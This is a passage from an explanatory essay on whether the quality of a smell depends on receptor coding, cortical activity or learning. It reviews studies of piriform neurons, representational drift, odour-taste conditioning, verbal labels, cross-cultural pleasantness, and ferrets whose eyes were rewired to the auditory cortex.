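In most sessions the patients also looked at pictures of things that matched the odours. Thirty-five of the 277 piriform neurons responded differently to different pictures. One neuron in the amygdala fired for the smell of banana, a picture of a banana and the written word. A piriform neuron did the same for liquorice, and also fired for the smell of anise, which often flavours liquorice sweets.

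These cells suggest that learned association affects activity even in an area that receives signals directly from the bulb. They also count against the idea that one such cell's firing is enough to produce a smell, since people do not usually smell liquorice when they read the word. However, the patients may have been imagining the smells, which the experiment did not test. It varied the odour, the picture and the word, and measured single-cell activity, ratings and choices of name. The patients did not judge how similar the odours seemed, which would have been better evidence about their quality.

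### The same odour at different strengths

Changing the dose is another way to separate stimulus from smell. Many odours remain recognisable as they get stronger, although the receptor pattern changes. Any activity that stays the same across doses may represent the odour's identity.

Roland, Deneux and colleagues (2017), in *Odor identity coding by distributed ensembles of neurons*, recorded calcium signals from the piriform cortex of anaesthetised mice. From the activity of about 1,700 neurons, a program could identify which of 13 odorants had been presented with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 8 per cent by guessing. Neurons that preferred the same odorant were scattered with no sign of clustering, so a large set of cells carried the information, with no particular spot for each odorant.

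The team then raised the concentration of three odorants up to a hundredfold. Patterns from repeated exposures to the weakest dose correlated at 0.67 on average. The correlation with the weakest dose fell to 0.53 for a dose ten times stronger and 0.36 for one a hundred times stronger. At that hundredfold difference, the patterns differed about as much as those for different odorants, yet rats can identify an odorant over a 50,000-fold range of concentration.

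About a tenth of the piriform neurons distinguished the odorants but responded much the same at every dose. A program that had learned an odorant at its strongest dose recognised it at the weakest dose 64 per cent of the time using these neurons, but only 19 per cent of the time, close to chance, using the others. The comparison favours the selected cells, since the team chose them for being little affected by dose. But such cells were more common than chance would predict at eight of the 13 places recorded, and only half as common among the output cells of the bulb.

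That would make the piriform cortex a better place than the bulb to look for an odour's identity. But the mice were unconscious, and Roland and colleagues measured only neural activity, so nobody knows whether these cells have any special role in an awake mouse.

In people, some activity in the olfactory bulb seems to reflect what a person perceives. *Olfactory bulb and cortex activity reflects subjective odor intensity perception*, a 2025 preprint, reports that rhythms in the human bulb and piriform cortex followed how strong an odour seemed more closely than its concentration. *Gamma and beta oscillatory signatures of the human olfactory bulb* (2026) reports that the bulb's faster rhythms also carry information about how pleasant an odour is. Strength and pleasantness are different from quality, but both results make it harder to treat the bulb's activity as a plain record of the molecules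 in the nose.

### Order and primacy

The bulb could also use timing to give an odour the same identity at different doses. The amount of odorant in the nose rises during a sniff, so the receptors that bind it best respond first. A stronger dose makes them all respond sooner and may activate others. The table gives invented response times for five glomeruli, in milliseconds after the start of a sniff.

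| Glomerulus | Odour X, weak | Odour X, strong | Odour Y, strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 120 | 60 | 100 |
| D | 170 | 85 | 75 |
| E | no response | 110 | 60 |

When the dose of X rises, glomerulus E also responds, every response comes sooner and the gaps between responses shrink. But A, B, C and D still respond in that order. In an order code, this sequence represents the odour, so X keeps its identity at both doses.

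A primacy code uses only the earliest glomeruli to respond and ignores their order. If the brain uses the first two, X is coded as "A and B" at either dose. Y's full sequence is A, B, E, D, C, so an order code distinguishes it from X, but a primacy code based on the first two glomeruli does not. A primacy code based on the first three would distinguish them.

In the November 2025 preprint *Order code in the olfactory system*, Samoilova, Harvey and colleagues compared the codes using recordings of glomeruli in seven mice. They used 24 odours, eight of them single odorants and 16 mixtures of two, and tested how well each code could identify an odour at a new dose or in a new mouse.

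The order code was right about 80 per cent of the time on both tests. The primacy code uses less information, but its results were not significantly different.

The preprint also tests the prediction that, if only early responses count, a receptor that is never among the first to respond is useless and its gene should decay over evolutionary time. In two mice tested with 65 odorants, nearly every receptor was among the ten earliest to respond to at least one odorant, and there were fewer exceptions than in randomised versions of the data. This supports primacy but doesn't favour it over a code based on the order of responses, since a receptor that responds early matters in both.

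The earliest glomeruli are also the beginning of the full sequence, so recordings that suit one code will usually suit the other, and the similar scores do not show that the brain uses both. Chong's mice were worse at recognising a pattern of light when its first two spots changed places, which is some evidence that order matters. A primacy code that included both spots would not have been affected by the swap. In support of primacy, Neuroscience News describes a mouse study led by NYU Langone Health that placed the key steps of identification in the bulb, with early signals taking priority over later ones.

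In people, order seems to matter less to how things smell. Perl, Nahum and colleagues (2020), in *The contribution of temporal coding to odor coding and odor perception*, delivered two odours in rapid succession, in one order or the reverse. Most participants could hardly tell the two orders apart, although they easily distinguished the pair from one of its components. They could tell the orders apart when they were told in advance that the odours came one after the other. People can therefore use the order, but it does not give the pair an obviously different quality. This does not rule out an order code, because the order of two whole odours is much coarser than the order in which glomeruli respond to a single odour.

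Any code based on timing needs a starting point. Mice sniff several times a second, and each sniff can serve as that point, but people usually take a single long sniff. According to Northwestern University's July 2026 news release *Mice can sniff like humans, humans can process odors like mice*, Andrew Sheriff, Christina Zelano and others recorded from the olfactory bulbs of healthy volunteers and found that one deliberate inhalation set off a rhythm of two to eight cycles a second, about the rate at which rodents sniff. *Temporal organization of odor responses in the human olfactory bulb*, which appears to be the preprint of the same study, adds that this rhythm organises the timing and size of the bulb's responses to odour.

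The human bulb may therefore have a clock fast enough for a timing code. The recordings do not show that the order in which glomeruli become active represents an odour, and the team did not test whether activity follows the molecule or the smell.

### Cells that change from week to week

All these recordings compare responses over a fairly short time. In 2021 Carl Schoonover, Andrew Fink, Richard Axel and others followed single neurons in the piriform cortex of mice for about a month. On any one day, the activity distinguished the odorants. But over time some cells stopped responding to an odorant and others started, and after 32 days a program trained on the first day's recordings identified odorants little better than chance.

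Neuroscientists call this representational drift. Pairing an odorant with a shock did not prevent it. Daily exposure slowed the drift, but it sped up again when the exposure stopped. The team measured activity in the cortex. The molecule stayed the same throughout, and the receptors and their glomeruli presumably did too.

Drift is a problem for the view that a smell's quality depends on particular cortical cells. Mice can recognise a learned odour weeks later, and coffee seems to smell much as it did last month. If human cells drift as mouse cells do, then either the quality of coffee's smell does not depend on which piriform cells are active, or it has changed without anyone noticing.

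Nobody has recorded from single piriform neurons in people for long enough to find out whether their responses drift. The nearest evidence comes from volunteers who wore nose plugs for a week. Dikeçligil and Gottfried report that activity patterns in the piriform and orbitofrontal cortex changed, then recovered after the plugs came out, while the volunteers' ability to detect and discriminate odours stayed almost the same. Patterns can evidently shift without much effect on performance, but tests of detection and discrimination don't measure what a smell is like.

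### How a smell could outlast its cells

The relations between patterns may stay the same even when the cells' responses change. Suppose that in January coffee makes three cells fire at rates of (4, 1, 0), toast at (3, 2, 0) and lavender at (0, 1, 4). By February the rates are (0, 4, 1), (0, 3, 2) and (4, 0, 1). Every pattern has changed, but the distance from coffee's pattern is still 1.4 to toast's and 5.7 to lavender's. According to quality-space theory, coffee therefore smells the same in both months.

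In 2018 Evan Schaffer, Larry Abbott and others used imaging and a mathematical model to show how different sets of piriform cells could preserve the similarities between odours. Each piriform cell receives input from a more or less random set of glomeruli, so the same odour should activate unrelated sets of cells in two people, or in the two halves of one brain. But odours that produce similar patterns in the bulb also produce similar patterns in the cortex. In the model, two unrelated sets of cells could support consistent judgements of quality across a range of odours.

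This makes the relational explanation plausible, but it compares different brains and hemispheres, not the same cells over time. Schoonover's mice kept distinct patterns for different odorants, but this does not establish that the distances between those patterns stayed the same. The explanation also has a practical difficulty, because a brain area that learned in January to respond to cell 1 as a sign of coffee would respond to lavender in February unless its connections kept adjusting as the piriform cells changed.

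Alternatively, the smell may depend on some part of the brain that drifts less. The glomeruli are an obvious candidate, because each keeps its receptor type even as the nose replaces its sensory cells. They could supply a steady signal that the cortex uses to identify the odour each time. That would be consistent with labelled lines in the bulb, but if quality depended on the glomeruli alone, the experience would not require the cortex.

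Some of the piriform cortex's outputs may also be more stable than others. Daste, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Projection-specific routing of odor information in the olfactory cortex*, recorded two groups of piriform neurons in mice as they smelled odours and learned to tell them apart. The activity of neurons that send signals back to the bulb changed a great deal with experience, while neurons that project to the medial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in choosing actions, kept a more stable signal across days.

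That stable signal indicated which odours led to a reward. It could explain how a mouse keeps choosing the right odour while many piriform cells change, but reward is closer to valence than to quality. A mouse could remember that an odour means water even if the odour no longer smelled quite the same. Daste and colleagues have found a possible stable route for information about reward, but nobody has yet found one for odour quality.

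The remaining possibility is that the experience drifts too. People would have trouble noticing because, like Dennett's coffee tasters, they can compare today's coffee with last year's only from memory. There is no direct evidence for such a change, and trained panels give stable profiles when retested, which counts against a large one. If coffee gradually came to smell more like lavender, people could detect the change by comparing the two side by side.

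If every smell drifted together and all their similarities stayed the same, side-by-side comparisons would not detect the drift. A quality-space theorist would say that nothing about the smells had changed. Someone who thinks quality is intrinsic could say that every smell had changed, but could not name any judgement or choice that would reveal it.

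## Learning, labels and context

In mice, the piriform cortex's response to an odour drifts even when nothing particular happens to the animal. Psychologists deliberately change people's experience of an odour by pairing it with sugar or an electric shock, having them sniff it for several minutes or giving it a new name, and then test whether it smells different. The odorant stays the same, and the receptors and nerve pathways more or less do too. Only what the person has learned changes, so if association fixes quality, the quality should also change.

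When someone says that an odour smells different, its quality may have changed, or the person may just like it better, notice a part of it they used to ignore or have found a better word for it. Experimenters can use discrimination, similarity ratings or adaptation to separate these possibilities. If learning has made two odours less alike in quality, people should find them easier to tell apart, though closer attention can also improve their scores. Similarity ratings avoid most of the vocabulary problem, but knowing an odour's source can influence them. Adaptation, which Gottfried's team used with lemon-like and vegetable-like odorants, requires no judgement. If smelling one odour no longer weakens the response to another, the brain has begun to treat the two as separate.

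### Odours that come to smell sweet

Sweetness is a taste, but people say that vanilla and strawberry smell sweet, probably because they have usually encountered these odours with sugar. In the 1990s Richard Stevenson, John Prescott and Robert Boakes tested this with unfamiliar odours such as lychee and water chestnut. Volunteers sipped one odour in a sugar solution and another in a citric acid solution. When they later sniffed the odours alone, the one paired with sugar smelled sweeter than before and the one paired with acid smelled sourer.

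Stevenson, Boakes and Prescott, in *Changes in Odor Sweetness Resulting from Implicit Learning of a Simultaneous Odor-Sweetness Association*, checked that people were not just saying what the experimenters hoped to hear. The experimenters did not know which odour was paired with sugar, and the training trials were disguised. The odour paired with sugar still increased in sweetness more than one paired with water, and the increase was as large in people who had not noticed the pairing as in those who had.

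Liking does not explain the result either. In *Hedonic and sensory characteristics of odors conditioned by pairing with tastants*, Yeomans, Mobini and colleagues found that pairing an odour with sugar made it smell sweeter without making people like it more on average. Whether liking changed depended on whether the person enjoyed sugar. In introducing their own study of 92 volunteers, Yeomans, Prescott and Gould describe the gain in sweetness as lasting and the effect on liking as less consistent.

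An indirect test makes it less likely that "sweet" is only a word people have learned to apply to the smell. Sugar makes sour things taste less sour, and *Confusing tastes and smells* reports that the smell of caramel does the same to citric acid. The caramel smell also makes sugar taste sweeter, while odours that smell less sweet make sugar taste less sweet. People were rating the taste in their mouths, so the smell seems to have added something that acts like sweetness. But they may think of sweet and sour as opposites and lower one rating when they raise the other.

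The effect does not always appear. In a 2021 experiment by Fondberg, Lundström and Seubert, people repeatedly chewed gum flavoured with basil or orange flower, but the odours did not come to smell sweeter (*Maximizing odour-induced taste enhancement*).

Even where it works, the training adds a note to the smell and leaves the rest much as it was, so lychee still smells like lychee, only sweeter. In later experiments Stevenson replaced the taste with a second odour. After people had repeatedly sniffed a mixture of a cherry odour and a smoky one, the cherry odour smelled smokier when they sniffed it alone. In 2004 Trevor Case, Stevenson and Rebecca Dempster showed that people found it harder to tell two odours apart if they had sniffed them as a mixture rather than separately. A change in liking or vocabulary would not explain the extra mistakes, so this is some of the best evidence that learning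 can alter the quality of a smell.

### Mirror-image odorants and electric shocks

Learning can also make odours easier to tell apart. In *Aversive learning enhances perceptual and cortical discrimination of indiscriminable odor cues* (2008), Wen Li, Jay Gottfried and others used pairs of mirror-image odorants that people could not distinguish. According to Perfumer & Flavorist, one pair was the two forms of rose oxide and the other the two forms of a butanol. Twelve volunteers sniffed three bottles at a time, two of which held the same form, and tried to pick the odd one out. They then received up to seven mild shocks while smelling one form from one of the pairs.

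Before the shocks, people picked the right bottle 33 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Afterwards their score for the shocked pair more than doubled, as National Geographic's *The smell of danger* reports, and their score for the other pair did not change. In brain scans, the two forms in the shocked pair also began to produce different patterns in the back of the piriform cortex, the same region that had responded to lemon-like and vegetable-like smells in Gottfried's earlier work.

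Fear alone would not produce this result, because a person who had only learned to fear the smell of rose oxide would fear both forms, which had smelled the same. The brain has to detect a difference between the forms to fear only one of them, and the nose does seem to respond differently to the two. The shocks therefore probably made the brain use a difference it had been ignoring. They could not have taught anyone to distinguish two odorants that excited every receptor equally.

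The smell itself may not have changed, since people still said the two forms smelled identical, as Young and colleagues note. The size of the improvement is also uncertain because there were only 12 volunteers. The same kind of training does not reliably sharpen vision. *Examining the impact of cue similarity and fear learning on perceptual tuning* describes an experiment with 245 people, in which some learned that stripes at a certain angle came with unpleasant pictures and the rest were controls. The learning did not make people better at telling similar angles apart, and a follow-up with 121 people gave the same result.

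People can also learn to tell similar odours apart without shocks. In *Nostril-specific and structure-based olfactory learning of chiral discrimination in human adults*, 12 people sniffed pairs of mirror-image molecules through one nostril, with the other pinched shut, and were told after each trial whether they had chosen correctly. Their scores began at 37 per cent, close to chance, and improved over about 12 days of training, but only for the trained nostril. Because each nostril has its own olfactory bulb, *Bilateral and unilateral odor processing and odor perception* suggests that the learning changed inhibitory cells in the bulb on the trained side. If people had only learned to concentrate harder or use better words, the other nostril should have improved too.

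Learning can alter the early stages of the smell pathway, so learning experiments do not hold everything else perfectly constant. Jones, Choi and colleagues (2008) trained mice to fear or like acetophenone, which excites the M71 receptor. The trained mice developed more M71 cells in the nose and larger M71 glomeruli. Each cell kept its receptor type, but the balance between nerve lines had shifted, so part of the effect of learning may have come from a stronger signal in the M71 line.

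### Exposure and expertise

Smelling an odour for a few minutes can change how people perceive related ones. In 2006 Wen Li, Gottfried and others had volunteers smell a single odorant for about three and a half minutes. Afterwards the volunteers were better at telling apart other odorants that shared its quality or its chemical group. Responses in the piriform and orbitofrontal cortex also grew, and people with a larger orbitofrontal response improved more. Nobody rewarded or punished the volunteers, so quality, or at least the ability to distinguish qualities, can change without people learning to associate the odour with something good or bad.

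Training can also teach a general skill. *Mixture discrimination training induces durable and generalizable olfactory learning*, published in February 2026, compared 12 people who practised on pairs of mixtures with 12 who practised on mirror-image odorants. The gains from practising on mixtures carried over to unpractised odours, while the gains from practising on mirror-image odorants were much more specific to the odorants used. Both groups kept their gains for the two weeks of follow-up. An improvement across many odours is more likely to come from a better way of attending to mixtures than from a change in how any one odour smells.

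Wine experts remember the smells of wines better than other people do, but they have no such advantage with other odours, according to research summarised by Cormiea (2021) in *Interactions with Language in Human Olfactory Perception*. How well they remember a wine's smell does not depend on whether they can name it, so vocabulary alone does not explain their memory. Years of tasting may have made wines smell more distinct to them, or they may smell what a novice smells but know which parts of it to remember.

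### One odour with two names

A mixture of isovaleric and butyric acids can smell like either parmesan cheese or vomit. In 2001 Rachel Herz and Julia von Clef had people smell this mixture and four other ambiguous odours in two sessions a week apart, giving each odour a pleasant name in one session and an unpleasant name in the other. Participants' evaluations changed dramatically with the name, according to Oxford University Press's *Sensation & Perception*. Herz and von Clef called this an olfactory illusion.

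In a later experiment with 50 people and four odorants, described in PsyPost's *Smelling with our eyes*, the name given to an odour changed both how much people liked it and whether they thought it was edible. In another later study, *Verbally Induced Olfactory Illusions Are Not Caused by Visual Processing*, 64 blind and sighted people gave odours an average pleasantness of 5.96 with a positive label, 5.25 with a neutral one and 4.53 with a negative one. The gap between the positive and negative averages is about one and a half times the typical spread between people. Labels had a larger effect on blind people, so the illusion does not depend on picturing what the label names.

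These ratings measure how pleasant a smell is, and knowing that something is vomit is a reason to dislike it even if it smells exactly like parmesan. People will also report smells when there is nothing to smell. In the 1970s Michael O'Mahony told British television and radio audiences that certain tones could make them smell something, and hundreds of people called in to report smells ranging from manure to honey.

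Brain scans show that words can affect areas that process smell. In a 2005 experiment described in HealthDay's *Science Sniffs Out the Secrets of Scent*, the label "cheddar cheese" activated one such area, but the label "body odor" did not. Clean air labelled "cheddar cheese" activated it too. The researchers could not tell whether the words had changed the perception or made people imagine a smell.

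Similarity ratings come closer to measuring quality. Researchers at the University of Tokyo gave people minty and citrus odours with labels such as "mint-menthol" and "eucalyptus-menthol", then presented the odours in pairs. Two identical odours seemed less alike when they had different names (Medical Xpress, 2024). Cormiea found that true names also change how similar odours seem. People arranged 16 food odours on a screen, with similar ones closer together, and labelling the bottles shifted the arrangement consistently. The shift appeared in 20 people who did the task both with and without labels, and also between separate groups totalling 60 people. However, the labelled arrangement also reflected facts about the foods unrelated to smell, so people may have been judging the foods as well as their odours.

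Cormiea and Fischer (2023), in *Odor discrimination is immune to the effects of verbal labels*, then ran the missing test of whether names affect how well people tell smells apart. They chose brown sugar and black pepper because names had made this pair seem much less alike. Nine bottles ranged from pure sugar to pure pepper in steps of 12.5 per cent. Over 108 trials, each person sniffed the bottles in random order and said whether each was more like reference bottle A or B. Only half of the 92 people included in the analysis knew what A and B contained.

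According to quality-space theory, learning the names should have made people better at telling the mixtures apart. Suppose that sugar and pepper are ten just-noticeable steps apart, so that a person can detect a 10 per cent change in the mixture. If names double that distance, there should be twenty steps, and the person should be able to detect a 5 per cent change. The names did change the ratings, but people who knew them switched from answering "A" to answering "B" no more sharply than people who did not, so the names had not added any steps.

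That is strong evidence against a change in quality as Young and colleagues define it. It is weaker evidence against a change in what the smell is like, because people could ignore the names and compare each bottle with the references. Cormiea and Fischer suggest that people use an early stage of processing to discriminate between odours and a later stage, which words can influence, to judge how they compare. If what a smell is like depends on the later stage, pepper may smell different to someone who knows it is pepper. Cormiea and Fischer also tested only one pair of odours, neither as ambiguous as the cheese mixture.

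| What changed | Telling the odours apart | How the odours seemed |
|---|---|---|
| Sniffing an odour with sugar | not tested | sweeter |
| Sniffing two odours as a mixture | harder | more like each other |
| A shock with one of two mirror-image odorants | easier | still identical |
| Learning the names of sugar and pepper | no change | less alike |

Shocks changed how well people discriminated between odours but not what they said about them, while names changed only what they said. Only sniffing two odours as a mixture changed both measures in the same direction. The measures are therefore not interchangeable, and an experiment that uses only one cannot establish whether the quality of the smell has changed.

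### Smelling as a match to memory

None of the experiments in the table used adaptation, but Donald Wilson used it in rats. *Understanding Categorical Learning in Neural Circuits Through the Primary Olfactory Cortex* (Stensola and Stensola, 2022) describes the results. After a rat had smelled a mixture of two odorants, cells in its olfactory bulb responded less to each odorant on its own. Cells in the front of the piriform cortex did the same after 10 seconds of exposure to the mixture, but not after 50. Within a minute, cells in the cortex had begun to distinguish the mixture from its parts.

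Wilson and Stevenson built a general theory on findings like these. They propose that the piriform cortex stores the patterns of activity it has received, and that the quality of a smell depends on which stored pattern the current input matches. Stevenson and Attuquayefio (2013), in *Human olfactory consciousness and cognition*, compare this to a computer memory that can retrieve a whole record from a fragment of it. The table gives a simplified example with four receptor types, where 1 means active and 0 means inactive.

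| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 | Sweet taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored pattern for caramel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stored pattern for vinegar | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A faint sniff | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

The faint sniff matches the caramel pattern on three of the four receptor types and the vinegar pattern on none, so the cortex completes it as caramel. Because the stored pattern includes a sweet taste, the caramel smells sweet even with no sugar in the mouth. Pairing an odour with sugar would add the sweet taste in the last column. Two mirror-image odorants would smell alike because both match the same stored pattern, and a shock might split that pattern in two.

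The theory also fits Stensola and Stensola's report that piriform cells respond to a familiar mixture in much the same way even when one component is missing. When an animal learns to tell very similar mixtures apart, the response patterns for them diverge. In *Experience-dependent evolution of odor mixture representations in piriform cortex* (2023), Berners-Lee, Shtrahman and colleagues found neurons in mice that distinguished a trained mixture from hundreds of others.

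In people, the same input may not always retrieve the same pattern. Stevenson and Attuquayefio describe experiments in which people repeatedly smelled a blend of two odours. The participants' ratings sometimes shifted towards one component, but they did not notice, even when the experimenters had told them what to look for. If the ratings reflect what the participants experienced, the quality of a smell can change within minutes while the molecules stay the same.

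The strongest evidence that perceiving odour quality requires memory comes from the patient H.M., who lost the ability to form new memories after surgery on both temporal lobes. Howard Eichenbaum and others reported in 1983 that H.M. could detect odours and judge their strength but could not tell them apart by quality. However, the surgery had also damaged his olfactory cortex, so he may have lost brain tissue needed to perceive odours, not just the memories to compare them with.

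A cortex could store the pattern for coffee from exposure alone, without associating it with breakfast or the word "coffee". Wilson and Stevenson's theory therefore gives learning a large role in quality, but it relies less on association than premise 6 of the argument for coding and association might suggest. The theory predicts that, for the coffee drinker with swapped receptors, coffee will at first match the stored pattern for lavender. With practice the cortex could store a separate pattern for the new input, but the theory leaves open whether coffee would then smell as it used to.

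### Pleasantness across cultures

If people learn what odours are like from the society they grow up in, people from different societies should disagree about them. In *The perception of odor pleasantness is shared across cultures*, Arshamian, Gerkin and colleagues (2022) asked 225 people from nine cultures to rank ten single odorants from most to least pleasant. The groups included hunter-gatherers in the rainforests of Southeast Asia, farmers in the highlands of Ecuador and city dwellers in Mexico and Thailand.

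The identity of the molecule explained 41 per cent of the variance in the rankings, and culture explained 6 per cent. The remaining 54 per cent was individual variation, which includes personal taste, inconsistency and error. When the researchers randomly reassigned people to cultures, culture still explained 2 per cent, so the 6 per cent is partly noise. When they altered the data so that each culture had its own preferences, culture explained 41 per cent, which shows that the method could have detected a large effect.

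A molecule's structure also predicted its place in the rankings. Arshamian and colleagues trained a computer model on New Yorkers' ratings of 466 other odorants. In each culture, the model's predictions for the ten test odorants agreed with people's rankings better than the ranking of a random member of that culture did. Some of this order may be present in the nose. In electrical recordings from people's nasal lining, a spot that responds strongly to one pleasant odorant tends to respond strongly to other pleasant ones.

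Other studies give culture a somewhat larger role. Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues (2026), in *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures*, tested 394 people aged 3 to 81 in Tanzania, Papua, Pakistan and Scotland. The average rankings of 11 odours correlated at 0.79 between cultures, and fish ranked last in all of them. But on a scale from 0 to 100, Hadza hunter-gatherers rated fish 48.5 and Pakistanis rated it 14. The Hadza used a simpler answer scale, which may account for some of the gap. An odour's perceived familiarity explained 13.5 per cent of the variance in how much people liked it. Young children disagreed with one another about as much as adults did, even though the adults had decades more exposure to their culture.

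These studies measured valence, so they provide little evidence on whether fish smells the same to a Hadza hunter as to a Scot. Drnovsek, Abraham and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring quality in *Demographic and geographical determinants of human olfactory perception of 909 individuals*. They had people in 16 regions rate odours on 12 scales, including "burnt", "bitter" and "medicinal", and used the ratings to calculate how similar each pair of odours was for each person. These similarities form a rough quality space. Region explained 8.2 per cent of the differences between people's spaces, and age and gender together explained less than 1 per cent. Most of the variation was between people in the same region, and receptor genes, personal history and careless rating could all contribute to it.

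### Newborns and the limits of association

People everywhere encounter ripe fruit and rotting meat and could learn the same responses to them, so agreement across cultures does not show that the responses are innate. Newborns have had less time to learn. In the 1970s Jacob Steiner reported that babies a few hours old, who had not yet eaten anything, grimaced at the smell of rotten eggs and relaxed at the smell of banana. Reactions were less clear-cut in later experiments with weaker odours.

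Even newborns have some experience of odours, because flavours from the mother's diet reach the womb. In 2000 Benoist Schaal and others compared babies whose mothers had eaten anise-flavoured food late in pregnancy with babies whose mothers had not. Soon after birth, the first group turned towards the smell of anise, while the others ignored it or turned away. A newborn's preference may therefore be learned before birth, although such learning probably doesn't explain an aversion to rotten eggs.

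On a strict association view, an odour has no quality or valence until someone learns to associate it with something. If so, newborns should be indifferent to odours they did not meet in the womb, chemical structure should not predict how people respond to an unfamiliar odorant, and enough training should be able to make any odour smell like any other. The evidence counts against the first two predictions, at least for valence, and the inborn pathways of flies and mice are clearer counterexamples than any known in people. On the third, training has made lychee smell sweeter and cherry smell smokier, but none of these experiments made one odour smell like an unrelated one.

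Few researchers hold such a strict view. Doty, who regards odour qualities as "cognitive constructs", attributes most of them to learned associations with the odours' sources but allows for biological differences between people. In a milder version, the receptors and early wiring provide a rough arrangement of odours, which learning then adjusts.

Learning by association requires the brain to treat some odours as more alike than others. Someone who has been sick after eating bad fish will also be wary of slightly different fish, but not of oranges, so the brain must already treat the two fish odours as more alike than either is to orange. Earlier learning could explain some of that similarity, but the earliest learning must rely on unlearned similarities.

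## Brain areas that receive input from another sense

In the learning experiments, an odour still reached the same parts of the brain, and only its associations with tastes, shocks and names changed. A much more drastic change is to send signals from one sense into a brain area that normally serves another. Something like this happens in people born blind, and surgeons can cause it in newborn animals. Both are examples of cross-modal plasticity.

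If the incoming signal and how the brain uses it determine quality, an area that receives input from a new sense should come to produce the qualities of that sense. But if each area has its own quality, as some of Müller's followers believed, an animal whose eyes were connected to its hearing area should hear light.

Nearly all the evidence concerns sight, hearing and touch. It is mostly about why one sense feels different from another, a coarser difference than that between the smells of coffee and lavender. But the argument for coding and association depends on the assumption that no patch of cortex has a fixed quality, and these experiments test it more directly than any work on smell.

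### Dominance and deference

In *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness* (2003), the philosophers Hurley and Noë named the two possible outcomes when an area of cortex begins to receive signals from a new source. Suppose one area normally receives signals from the arm, and activity there feels like a touch on the arm. Then the arm's signals stop, and signals from the face, which normally go to a different area, begin to reach the arm's area. If a touch on the face now feels like a touch on the arm, the area has kept its old quality, which is called cortical dominance. If it feels only like a touch on the face, the area has taken on the quality of its new input, which is called cortical deference.

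Hurley and Noë think that both dominance and deference occur. Some people who have lost an arm feel a stroke on the cheek both there and on the missing arm, which looks like dominance. People who have been blind since early childhood use their visual cortex when they read Braille, but they feel touch, which looks like deference.

Synaesthesia is hard to reconcile with two possible rules for when the cortex defers to new input and when it dominates. One rule is that it defers when the input comes from a different sense and dominates when it comes from the same one. The other is that a young brain defers and a mature one dominates. Some synaesthetes see colours when they hear words, and hearing words activates a colour area in their visual cortex. The input comes from another sense, and they have had the experience for as long as they can remember, so under either rule the cortex should defer,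 but they see colour. Hurley and Noë also object that neither rule would explain much. Even if one of them held without exception, we would still want to know why age, or a change of sense, made the difference.

Hurley and Noë's own explanation is that each sense changes in its own way as a person moves. When a person blinks or moves their eyes, what they see changes but what they hear does not. As they walk towards a radio, it looks larger and sounds louder. Hurley and Noë hold that people's practical grasp of these patterns makes an experience one of seeing or of hearing. A rerouted signal should therefore lead to deference if it changes the pattern systematically and the person can move about and learn the new one. The old quality should remain if the person stays passive, or if the signal reaches an area whose activity has little to do with anything they do.

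When an experimenter strokes an amputee's cheek, the amputee can feel it in the missing arm. On this account, Hurley and Noë would expect that feeling to give way to an ordinary feeling in the face if amputees stroked their own cheeks while watching in a mirror.

The theory addresses only why brain activity feels one way rather than another. *Neural dominance, neural deference, and sensorimotor dynamics* (2007), Hurley's later restatement, separates this question from why brain activity feels like anything at all. The theory is compatible with the claim that a difference in experience requires a difference in the brain, so its supporters can accept premise 3 of the argument for coding and association.

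The theory is harder to apply to individual smells. A smell grows stronger when a person sniffs or moves closer to its source, but the smells of coffee and lavender change in almost the same way. The theory may explain why both are smells and not sounds, but not much about why they smell different. Hurley and Noë extend it to differences within a sense, and they can describe the movements in detail for left and right in vision, but nobody has given a similar account of thousands of odours.

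### Ferrets whose eyes feed the hearing cortex

In a normal ferret, signals from the retina and the ear pass through separate relays in the thalamus on their way to the cortex. Mriganka Sur's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology cut off the normal input to the hearing relay in newborn ferrets. Fibres from the retina then grew into that relay, which passed their signals on to the primary auditory cortex. The fibres from the relay to the cortex were the usual ones, so the surgery mainly changed where the signals came from.

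In the primary visual cortex, each cell responds best to edges at a particular tilt. Neighbouring cells mostly respond best to similar tilts, but at certain points cells for all the different tilts meet like the vanes of a pinwheel. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, looked for this distinctive layout in the auditory cortex of four rewired ferrets. They showed the animals striped patterns at different tilts and photographed the surface of the cortex, which reflects slightly less light where its cells are active. They also injected a tracer to see which cells were connected.

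| | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | no response to the stripes |
| Patches of cells connected to one spot | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Direction in which the connections spread | side to side | side to side | front to back |

Cells in the rewired cortex were as selective for particular tilts as cells in the visual cortex, and fired about as strongly. But the map of tilts was less regular, and the regions that responded best to a single tilt were larger. The new input had shaped much of the circuitry without turning the area into an ordinary visual cortex. The rewired area also kept its connections with other hearing areas and formed none with the visual cortex.

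After those results on neural activity and wiring, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested how the animals interpreted the signal. They rewired only one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to go to one spout after a light and another after a sound. During training, the lights appeared only where the normal side of the brain would process them, so the ferrets learned how to respond to light without using the rewired pathway.

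To test the ferrets, the researchers showed a light in the part of the visual field that the animals could see only through the rewired pathway. A ferret that heard the light as a sound should have gone to the sound spout. The ferrets went to the light spout, and they stopped doing so after the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. They could also use the rewired pathway to tell wide stripes from narrow ones, though less finely than with normal vision. In the same year, Douglas Frost, Maurice Ptito and others reported that hamsters with similar surgery could tell visual patterns apart and lost this ability when their auditory cortex was damaged.

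Pallas Lab describes the ferret result as evidence against the belief that activity in the auditory cortex always produces a sensation of sound. Yuting Mao, working in the same laboratory, later found that rewired cortex processed its remaining auditory input less well.

The ferret experiment held the stimulus and the eye's receptors constant, changed the destination of the nerve fibres, and measured trained behaviour. It is good evidence that the signal's origin can matter more than the area it reaches. It is less clear that it shows a change of quality, and the philosopher Ned Block doubted that it does. The ferrets had only two spouts to choose from. A light on the rewired side might have produced an experience unlike anything a normal ferret has, but one that still resembled seeing in one respect, for example by coming from a definite place and shifting as the ferret turned its head.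 That resemblance would be enough to send the animal to the light spout. A third spout, trained with a touch or a puff of air, would have made it somewhat harder for the ferret to choose the light spout by default.

### Touch and the visual cortex of blind people

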